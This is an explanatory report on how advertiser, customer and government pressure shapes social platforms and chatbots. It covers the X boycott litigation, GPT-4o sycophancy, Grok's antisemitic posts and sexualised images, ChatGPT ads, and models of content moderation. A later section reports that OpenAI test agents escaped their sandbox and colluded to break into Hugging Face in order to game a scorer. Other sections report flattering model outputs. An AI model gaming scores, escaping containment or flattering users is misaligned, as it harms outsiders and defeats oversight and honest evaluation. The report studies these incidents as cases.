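The agencies' defenders can answer that shared definitions save each client the work of writing its own, and that most clients want to avoid terrorism, pornography and slurs. Many companies may make similar choices because they have similar preferences. Clients also set their own standards under the industry's model contract, described earlier. Because the agencies settled, no court has decided whether the common standards reduced competition or merely gave clients what they asked for.

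The orders also prohibit more than collusion. Even an agency that draws up a political exclusion list by itself may not use it unless a client tells it to. Regulators often defend such broad terms as a way to stop a defendant from repeating the offence by another route. But the broader the terms, the more they resemble government control over which opinions a private business may decline to support.

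That raises a question under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In a 1982 case, *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a boycott by Black residents of white-owned shops in Mississippi, because they were seeking political and social change. In 1990 it refused the same protection to the Washington lawyers, who wanted higher pay for themselves. Advertisers fall between the two, because they may object to racism but also want to protect their sales. On X, it was often impossible to tell which motive mattered more.

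The Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* treats it as an open constitutional question how far government agencies may go in joining efforts to break up an ideological boycott. A related case suggests that there is some limit. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked an FTC investigation of Media Matters, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. But that ruling protected a critic that publishes articles, and it is unclear whether the same reasoning would protect advertising agencies.

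Both descriptions can be partly right. An agreement among competing agencies can be unlawful even if each member could lawfully have made the same choice alone. The evidence of common standards is strong, since GARM published them. The evidence that the standards caused X's losses is much weaker, because they did not require anyone to leave, and X lost hundreds of advertisers for reasons that each could read in the news.

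### What an individual advertiser may still do

A company acting alone can still stop buying ads on X, reduce its spending or refuse to start, whether because of hate speech, Musk's opinions or ads that don't sell enough. It can also say publicly why it left. The orders bind the agencies that signed them, not their clients, and X's suit depended on an alleged agreement.

An advertiser that wants its agency to avoid certain political content must now give an express instruction. The agency can follow an exclusion list that the advertiser writes or has someone else develop for it. But WPP can't pass that list on to its other clients, or apply a political list by default for clients that never asked for one. A company with a large marketing department can manage this easily, but a small one may leave the settings alone.

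Acting with other companies is riskier. The dismissal in March 2026 favours advertisers, but X has appealed with the Justice Department's support, so a joint withdrawal could still lead to years of litigation. It is safest for each company to decide separately and record its own reasons. This makes a boycott much harder to organise, because each company must give up its advertising without knowing whether any other will.

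## AI chatbots: what paying customers have and have not corrected

Unlike most users of YouTube, Facebook and X, many chatbot users pay for the product, and they see its faults directly in its answers. Customer pressure should therefore be more likely to correct chatbots than it was to correct recommender systems, at least where the customer is also the person harmed.

### Who pays

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had about $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. More than half came from businesses, a share OpenAI had expected to reach only by the end of the year, according to its president, Greg Brockman (Blake 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). Most of the rest came from individual subscribers.

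Advertisers are a new and fast-growing source of revenue. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that ads were bringing in $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These figures are run rates, which project a short period's revenue over a full year, so a shopping holiday inflates them. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's total run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. Ads therefore made up 4% to 6% of the total, compared with about 98% at Meta.

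Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and runs no ads. It said businesses provided about 80% of its revenue in 2025. Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini, has long earned most of its money from advertising.

Both specialist companies could survive losing many customers. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on its filing to go public. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion, though it expected to spend $45 billion more in 2026 than it took in.

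The five levels of change apply differently to a chatbot, because it writes its own answers rather than ranking other people's posts. Removal can mean deleting an answer, switching off a feature or withdrawing a whole model. The closest equivalent of demotion is an instruction or filter that makes certain answers rarer. A change of objective means changing the reward signals, the scores that a company trains its model to increase.

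### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI says that in training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a mixture of reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting flattery.

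An invented example shows how that could happen. A user asks about putting all their savings into a friend's restaurant. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the predicted user rating is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If w is the weight on user ratings, the totals are:

- Candid answer: 0.8 + 0.5w
- Flattering answer: 0.5 + 0.9w

The candid answer wins when w is below 0.75. When w is 1, it loses by 1.3 to 1.4, even though nobody at the company has decided to reward flattery. OpenAI did not publish its real weights.

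Customers' approval also helped the update pass its final checks. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test before a launch, and it followed the users' ratings despite the testers' unease.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use, including users' feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

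Changing the instructions was a level-four measure. Restoring the old model went further, because it withdrew a model trained on the new mixture of rewards. Customers contributed to this by complaining rather than leaving. Four days was too short for cancellations to show up as lost income, and many of the people who publicly mocked the flattery had never paid for ChatGPT.

OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user ratings were good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This resembles YouTube's move from watch time to valued watch time, and it also leaves out people who aren't using the product. A person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that keeps agreeing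 with them about a quarrel, while the other party to the quarrel has no way to rate its answers.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Researchers had described the problem before OpenAI encountered it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined data in which people had chosen the better of two answers, the kind of data companies use to train chatbots. Agreement with the user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer people chose. In a minority of cases, both people and the models trained to imitate their choices preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training repeats the comparison many times, so a modest bias in the ratings can have a large effect on the model.

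In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

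If people who pay for chatbots behave like the participants, a company that follows its customers' preferences will make its model more flattering. Part of the harm also falls on people other than the customer, such as the friend or partner who never gets an apology. But the participants only reported their intentions after brief conversations, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone stayed subscribed for longer. The reception of the April update also suggests that people may dislike praise when it is heavy enough to notice, even if they like agreement that they mistake for good judgement. Complaints would then correct only the most obvious flattery.

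### Customers campaign to keep GPT-4o

The restored GPT-4o was still warmer than many later models, and some users had grown attached to it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without notice. Users protested, and many threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Some said they had lost a friend or a creative partner. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. A week later, the company made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

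This was probably the clearest success for customer pressure in chatbots up to then. Paying users quickly got OpenAI to change both which models it offered and how the newest one behaved. Their pressure also pushed the company towards the agreeableness that had caused trouble in April. Some campaigners preferred GPT-4o's prose or had built their work around it, and they were not asking for the April version, but OpenAI could not easily satisfy them without making its models more agreeable. Later in August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. The family and the subscribers who wanted the model back were asking for opposite things, but only the subscribers could put pressure on OpenAI by threatening to cancel.

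OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite a second campaign to keep it. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That could be hundreds of thousands of people, but they supplied too little of OpenAI's revenue to prevent the retirement.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has a different set of payers. It answers questions inside X, so X's advertisers help to pay for its audience, alongside subscribers and businesses that license the model. By mid-2025 those advertisers had already withdrawn most of the money they once spent on the site.

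On 8 July 2025 Grok published antisemitic replies on X, including praise of Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted posts, removed that instruction and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. It later apologised and said that for 16 hours outdated instructions, including one to keep replies engaging, had made Grok copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

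Deleting posts is level three, and rewriting the instructions is close to level four. xAI announced no change to what it trained Grok to maximise.

Advertisers did not leave in a wave afterwards, as they had in November 2023. SpaceX's figures imply that X earned slightly more from ads in the second half of 2025 than in the first. Ad spending usually rises towards Christmas, so the increase doesn't show that advertisers were content, but it does make it unlikely that there was a large boycott. The companies most troubled by Nazi material had largely left already, and those that had returned, some under threat of a lawsuit, had reason to keep quiet.

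*Wired* reported that the General Services Administration, which buys technology for American government agencies, dropped xAI from a planned announcement after the posts. But in September it signed an agreement to offer Grok for 42 cents per agency. The Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on 14 July, six days after the posts. It was one of four such contracts with AI companies. Such buyers want a capable model on their own systems, where Grok's public replies don't appear.

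### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly on X. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Using a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

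| Date in January 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | X | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| 9 | Three US senators | Asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, the British media regulator | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| 14 | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI |
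| 14 | X | Said that Grok on X would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, for any user |
| 26 | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation of X |

X first responded by letting only paying subscribers make the images. This may have discouraged abuse, since subscribers have given a name and card details, but it also gave X a financial incentive to keep allowing the images. The women in the photographs were not buying anything from X, and many may not have had an account.

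The broader restriction came five days later, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the product and a regulator that can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue had begun investigating. Both countries restored access once X had promised safeguards. Governments were probably the main cause, given the order of events and the lack of any comparable move by advertisers. Press coverage and public disgust were intense in the same two weeks, so they surely contributed.

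Apple and Google left both of Musk's apps in their stores. An app store has more power over a chatbot than almost any single customer, because removal would immediately cut the chatbot off from new phone users. But the stores earn commission on subscriptions, and removing the apps would have risked another lawsuit, since xAI had sued Apple in August 2025 over how it ranked chatbots.

The restriction was a filter on one kind of output, roughly level four. When Reuters reporters tested Grok a few weeks later, it still produced sexualised pictures of them in many cases, even when they told it that the person in the photo had not consented.

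Some advertisers may have quietly left X over the images, which could explain part of the fall in its ad revenue in early 2026. But no published figures separate the effect of any such departures from that of the new advertising software.

### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

OpenAI published rules for ads in January 2026, before it had shown any. It promised to label ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It also said it would not sell conversations to advertisers or optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The rules excluded ads for users under 18 and ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February, with adults using the free version or the cheapest subscription.

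The rule on sensitive topics resembles the brand-safety rules that YouTube and Facebook adopted under pressure, except that OpenAI had it ready before any advertiser could complain. It also protects users, for example by keeping ads for miracle diets away from someone asking about an eating disorder. But it governs only ad placement, the lowest of the five levels, so it would keep ads away from a dangerous answer to a depressed teenager without making the answer any safer.

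ChatGPT's ads are selected outside the system that generates its replies, so a slow ad can't delay an answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that software turns the context of a chat into search queries and numerical representations, then uses these to find possible ads. A language model trained for the purpose also interprets the chat and suggests candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that an auction follows.

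Keeping the ad system separate from the answering model makes it hard for an advertiser to pay for a particular sentence, but it does less to prevent ad revenue from influencing answers more slowly. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of its answering model. Version A answers a question about back pain, while Version B answers it and then asks whether the user would like to compare office chairs. Neither version receives ad data, but users of B talk more about shopping, so B's conversations earn 1.2 cents each to A's 1.0. If managers release B because of those figures, ad revenue has changed the answers without any contact between the two systems. The GPT-4o episode shows that good results from a user test could outweigh testers' doubts at OpenAI. The company's promise not to optimise for time spent addresses part of this risk, but outsiders can't check how it chooses between versions.

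No public study appears to show that ads have altered ChatGPT's answers. Researchers could test for this by asking the same questions on accounts with and without ads over several months, though those accounts may also use different models.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot built for the experiment, with either no ads, labelled ads in its answers, or unlabelled ads in its answers. Participants struggled to detect the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned of the ads, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive. ChatGPT's ads are labelled and appear outside the answer, so these results don't apply to them. But the results do suggest that customers would be unlikely to notice if a company broke a promise to keep ads out of its answers.

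So far, advertisers' public demands have been for better results. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that in late August ad agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that ChatGPT's ads did not perform well. This pressure encourages OpenAI to match ads more closely to the conversation and collect more data on what users do next, but gives it no reason to make ChatGPT's answers safer.

The advertisers are also becoming too numerous for a boycott by famous brands to matter much. More than 100,000 had run campaigns by October 2026, when the service reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. If all of them were still buying, $2 billion a year would average at most $20,000 each. Advertising is already "one pillar" of the business, beside subscriptions and sales to companies, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026),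 and it helps pay for the free version that most ChatGPT users rely on.

Subscribers can avoid ads by paying more or switching to another chatbot. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking chatbots that slip sales pitches into their advice, and promised to keep Claude free of ads. Such competition could discipline OpenAI, since a user who stops trusting ChatGPT's recommendations can switch within minutes. But it can only correct faults that users can notice or that a rival has reason to point out.

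### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person approving each one. They got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were looking for another way to get a passing score. Their main aim in the attack seems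 to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

This is a purer example of a misaligned objective than watch time. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' skill, but the agents pursued the score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during an earlier training run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and that the training reinforced this. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

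Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or its customers.

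### Who found the incidents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

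An OpenAI team had noticed part of the problem in late May, when it saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. But the people who dealt with a related failure in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on.

In another case, outside researchers uncovered more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to DseWiki, a German-language coding site. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks. The company said it had chosen not to announce the incident because it was similar to ones already disclosed (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more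 than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026).

The accounts of these discoveries credit a victim's security team, OpenAI's own monitoring, independent researchers and journalists, but no business customers. Customers had little chance of noticing, because the main model behind the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not sell.

### Did business customers leave?

No large business appears to have announced that it was leaving OpenAI over the incidents, and the revenue figures show no sign of a mass departure. OpenAI's enterprise run rate grew by 32% in July (杨, in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, a Chinese report of remarks by Friar), but most of that growth came before customers knew, since OpenAI admitted responsibility only on 21 July. The figure for the whole quarter is more useful because it includes ten weeks of bad news. OpenAI told Forlini that its enterprise run rate doubled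 between July and September.

If both figures use the same measure, growth averaged about 23% a month in August and September, down from 32% in July (1.32 × 1.23 × 1.23 is roughly 2). The incidents may have reduced OpenAI's sales, but growth of 32% a month rarely lasts even without a scandal, and 23% would still be very fast.

In October and November, total revenue stopped growing and was about 20% below OpenAI's targets. According to the report that Forlini summarises, this was at least partly because a new model, GPT-6.2, was poorly received. Forlini also describes strong competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. The article does not mention the incidents. Customers bought more from OpenAI in the months when its agents were breaking into other people's computers, but seem to have held back spending within weeks when some of them disliked using a new model.

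These figures have weaknesses. OpenAI is a private company and does not explain how it calculates its run rate. In October the total turned out to be about $20 billion lower than previously reported (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Total revenue can also rise while some customers leave, as it did at Facebook in 2020. Large companies often sign contracts for a year or more, so some departures would not show until 2027. Negotiations are private too, and a bank that obtained stricter security terms in August would have had no reason to disclose them.

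Customers also had a fair reason to stay. OpenAI said the incident did not affect their data or service. The products it sells have safeguards that the test left out, and the company later found that agents' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The incident harmed Hugging Face and other outsiders, so customers whose own systems were unaffected could decide that it did not concern them.

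Buyers who did worry could protect themselves without changing suppliers. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advises businesses to limit how much agents can do alone, contain failures and plan for recovery. These precautions are sensible and resemble an advertiser's exclusion list. They make the customer safer but don't change how the AI company trains its models.

OpenAI used security as a selling point. In October its CFO, Friar, told an Irish government summit that businesses using cheap Chinese models were risking their security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security*, reported this alongside the fact that OpenAI's own models had broken into four Australian agencies.

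### What OpenAI changed, and California's lawsuit

By the end of August, OpenAI had locked away the model that led the attack, paused some training and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company also began to require that its more capable models have their written reasoning monitored whenever they used tools in training or testing. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

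Most of these measures restrict what a model can do without changing its aims, but one reaches the fifth level. OpenAI is expanding its use of scoring systems in which an agent's score depends on how it completed a task as well as whether it did. These systems also reward the agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent trained this way can score well by reporting that a task is impossible, which the agents in July had no good way to do. OpenAI has not yet published evidence that this prevents similar behaviour in new situations.

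Customers were buying more at the time, so their behaviour can't explain the changes, though OpenAI's fear of losing them might. In December Friar said that trust was one of investors' two main concerns, and that OpenAI would hold back a model that was not ready and answer for it to customers, regulators and governments, according to 中财网's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). But the company had more direct reasons to act. The agents had gained control of part of its research systems, it was preparing a more capable model, and within days of its admission executives elsewhere in the industry were publicly demanding a fuller explanation, as Fortune (2026) reported.

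California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. OpenAI had described its new measures almost three months earlier, so the suit did not prompt them, although the company's lawyers must have expected something like it since July. Unlike a dissatisfied customer, a state can demand internal documents, act for people who never bought anything from OpenAI, and ask a court for an order that remains in force after public attention fades.

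## An economic account of when the pressure works

OpenAI's business customers had little reason of their own to leave after its agents broke into Hugging Face, because the attack harmed someone else. Economists call a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality. Much of the damage critics attribute to recommender systems is an externality. For example, someone harmed by a radicalised viewer neither watched the video nor bought the ad shown before it. An economic model of an ad-funded platform can show when advertisers' spending gives the platform a reason to remove harmful content, and why externalities don't affect that decision.

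### Users, advertisers and the platform

Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, model a single platform that is free for users and sells space to advertisers. It carries one unit of safe content and up to one unit of unsafe content. Unsafe content is bad for brands but not plainly illegal. The platform chooses how strictly to moderate, m, from 0 (removing nothing) to 1 (removing all unsafe content). The amount of unsafe content that remains, θ(m), falls from 1 to 0 as m rises.

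A user who joins the platform gets:

u + φθ(m) − γa

Here u is the value of the safe content, φ is the value of the unsafe content (negative if users dislike it), a is the number of ads, and γ is the annoyance each ad causes.

An advertiser gets:

rn − λθ(m) − p

Here n is the number of users, r is what the advertiser earns from each user, λ is the damage unsafe content does to the advertiser's reputation, and p is the price of the ad.

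The platform's profit is:

ap − C(m)

C(m) is the cost of moderation, which rises faster as the platform moves on to harder cases. Each user and advertiser has an alternative, such as advertising on television, and joins only if the platform is better. Some have better alternatives than others, so a slight improvement in the platform attracts a few more users and advertisers.

If φ is positive, users like what advertisers dislike, and the two groups have "conflicting" preferences. If φ is negative, their preferences are "congruent". (The paper's introduction attaches these labels the other way round, but its model section uses them as here.)

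Stricter moderation affects advertisers in two ways. The brand-safety effect always attracts them, because less unsafe content means less damage to their reputation. The eyeball effect depends on whether users like unsafe content. If they dislike it, removing it brings in a larger audience, which also attracts advertisers. If they like it, some leave and each ad reaches fewer people.

When the alternatives are spread evenly, stricter moderation attracts advertisers at a given price only if λ is greater than rφ. Here λ is what an advertiser gains when the platform removes a unit of unsafe content, and rφ is what the advertiser loses because some users leave. If λ is smaller than rφ, the platform removes nothing, even if moderation were free.

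### A simplified case in numbers

The following case is simpler than any in the paper. Ads annoy no one (γ = 0), each user is worth 1 to an advertiser (r = 1), alternatives are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and θ = 1 − m. Madio and Quinn assume that γ is above 0 and r is below 1.

The number of users is then u + φθ, and the number of advertisers is ru + (rφ − λ)θ − p. Revenue is the price times the number of advertisers. It is highest when the price is half of ru + (rφ − λ)θ, which makes revenue:

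(ru + (rφ − λ)θ)² ÷ 4

Suppose that u is 0.6 and φ is 0.2, so users mildly enjoy the unsafe content.

| Damage to advertisers (λ) | Revenue with no moderation | Revenue with full moderation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1225 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Removing the unsafe content would cut the platform's revenue by more than a quarter when λ is 0.1, but would more than double it when λ is 0.4.

Moderation also costs money, so a platform that gives way to advertisers will often stop partway. Suppose λ is 0.4 and moderation costs 0.05m². The platform earns a profit of 0.04 whether it removes nothing or everything. It earns the most, 0.05, by removing half, which brings in revenue of 0.0625 and costs 0.0125.

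Greater damage to advertisers doesn't always lead to more moderation. If moderation costs three times as much, the platform removes about 14% of the unsafe content when λ is 0.4, 18% when λ is 0.6, and 14% when λ is 0.7. At 0.7, so few advertisers are left that the platform gains little by pleasing them. X may have come close to this position after most of its large advertisers left.

None of the figures in the table depends on harm to third parties, so they would all stay the same if the unsafe content also led some viewers to attack strangers.

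### Adding a brand-safety filter

Madio and Quinn do not model brand-safety tools, but the simplified case can easily include one. Suppose that λ is 0.4 and the platform offers a filter that removes three quarters of the risk of appearing beside unsafe content, which lowers λ to 0.1. Revenue without moderation rises from 0.04 to 0.1225. The platform would earn only 0.09 by removing all unsafe content, so it no longer has an incentive to moderate. In this example, any filter that removes more than half of the risk has the same effect, because it brings λ below 0.2.

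Everyone in the market prefers the filter to full moderation. The platform earns more, advertisers buy more ads despite the higher price, and the number of users is 0.8 instead of 0.6. With the filter, all the unsafe content stays online, and the only people who could lose are those outside the market whom it harms.

In ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022), the economist Rafael Jiménez-Durán also argues that a platform doesn't need to moderate content to protect brands, because it can adjust how many ads different users see. He concludes that the main financial reason to moderate is to keep users engaged.

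A filter works this well only if the damage comes from ads appearing next to harmful content. It would not have satisfied the companies that left X in November 2023 over Musk's own post, or the civil rights groups that objected to Facebook's treatment of hate speech in general. Brand-safety classifiers make many mistakes, so the assumption that a filter removes three quarters of the risk may be optimistic. The model also leaves out the possibility that creators who lose ad income will make fewer harmful videos, which would benefit outsiders after all.

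### Too little moderation, or too much

Madio and Quinn also compare the platform's choice with the amount of moderation that would maximise welfare, defined as the platform's profit plus the gains to advertisers and users. They first leave out any pleasure users take in unsafe content.

By this measure, the platform moderates too much when users hardly care about unsafe content but advertisers care a great deal. It moderates too little when users strongly dislike the content, even though users and advertisers then want the same thing, because a safer platform attracts more ads, which annoy users and reduce the platform's gain from moderation. It can also moderate too little when users enjoy unsafe content and the damage to advertisers is moderate. If users' enjoyment counts towards welfare, too much moderation becomes more common. The comparison uses one set of values for the other quantities,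 so different values could shift the boundaries between these cases.

"Too much" here means too much for the platform, its advertisers and its users. Stricter moderation could still be worthwhile if it prevented violence against other people. The calculation also leaves out creators, including those who lost income because a classifier reacted to the word "gay". Counting their losses would strengthen the case for less moderation.

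Competition between platforms can loosen or tighten moderation. In another version of the model, two platforms compete for users, who each join only one, while advertisers can buy space on both. As users become more willing to switch, both platforms moderate less if φ is greater than −λγ/2. Users who like unsafe content will leave a strict platform for its rival, and advertisers will follow them. Even users who slightly dislike the content can have this effect, because they also dislike the extra ads that a safer platform attracts. For example, if λ is 0.4 and γ is 0.5, the threshold is −0.1, so competition loosens moderation when φ is −0.05 and tightens it when φ is −0.2.

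*Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models two platforms that compete by choosing how much harmful but engaging content to show. In this model, campaigns that make people more aware of the harm can benefit all users, but they may also increase the dominant platform's market share.

Some government measures could weaken advertisers' influence. Madio and Quinn find that a tax on ad revenue reduces moderation, because the platform keeps less of what it earns by pleasing advertisers. A legal requirement to moderate more strictly avoids this problem, but it can leave users who only slightly dislike unsafe content worse off. The platform raises its ad price by less than advertisers gain from the safer surroundings, so it also shows more ads.

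### Do toxic posts keep people on the site?

The sign of φ, which the model does not specify, largely determines whether advertisers have to overcome a platform's interest in its audience. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested it with 742 people who installed a browser extension. The extension recorded what everyone saw for two weeks, then hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks, without telling them when the hiding started.

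The extension hid about 7% of posts and comments, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The treated group spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer ads there. They also saw about 6% fewer ads on Twitter, though that result was only weakly significant. To earn the same revenue from fewer ads, Facebook would have to charge about 37% more per ad and Twitter about 6% more.

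People spent some of the time they saved on other social media, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that cleans up alone therefore loses attention to its rivals, much as in Madio and Quinn's model with competition. If every platform cleaned up, each might lose less. The treated group's own posts became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Their readers benefited, but a platform would not capture the benefit to people who read those posts elsewhere or never used the site.

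The researchers recruited heavy desktop users, mostly through Twitter ads, so the percentages may not apply to everyone. The experiment also hid posts only for individual participants and left the platforms otherwise unchanged. A platform that removed the same posts for everybody would change the conversation, and people who had left because of abuse might return.

Kalra (2024) found a similar trade-off in a much larger experiment on five million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. When random posts replaced the personalised feed, users saw 27% less content hostile to minorities, but usage fell by 35%. This is weaker evidence about φ, because a random feed also shows people fewer of the cookery or cricket videos they want.

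More engagement doesn't show that users like toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also surveyed 4,120 people and found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Someone may dislike an insult and still read the replies. In Madio and Quinn's model, φ stands for enjoyment, but a platform that sells ads profits from attention, so it can behave as if φ were positive even when its users would rather not see the content.

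A newer experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), found that hiding toxic posts from some of 664 users for six weeks worsened their symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect. The users who stopped seeing toxic posts also felt lonelier, perhaps because they missed arguments among people they knew. The paper does not conclude that platforms should leave hate speech up, since other research links it to violence against minorities. But if toxic posts make some readers less lonely while endangering other people, even a platform that cared only about its users' welfare might keep too many of them.

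### What happens to the people under attack

The people whom hateful posts target may react differently from those who only see them. In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) collected 6,000 tweets that denied the Holocaust or contained slurs, almost all about disability, and reported a random half to Twitter. Reporting made a tweet 66% more likely to disappear within three weeks, an increase of only 1.4 percentage points.

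Users whose tweets were reported used Twitter about as much as before, and their later posts were about as hateful. But the people they had been replying to spent roughly 10% more time on the site, or ten more minutes a week. This effect is surprisingly large given that Twitter left most of the reported tweets online. Twitter also temporarily locked some accounts, and these locks, which outsiders could not observe, may explain part of the effect.

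The two sets of experiments are compatible, because bystanders look at toxic posts for longer while targets stay away. φ can therefore be positive for bystanders and negative for targets. Madio and Quinn give all users the same φ, and suggest that if it differed between groups, a platform would follow the larger group's preference. Bystanders usually outnumber targets, so by that reasoning the platform would neglect the targets, who suffer most, unless their absence cost it a lot of ad revenue.

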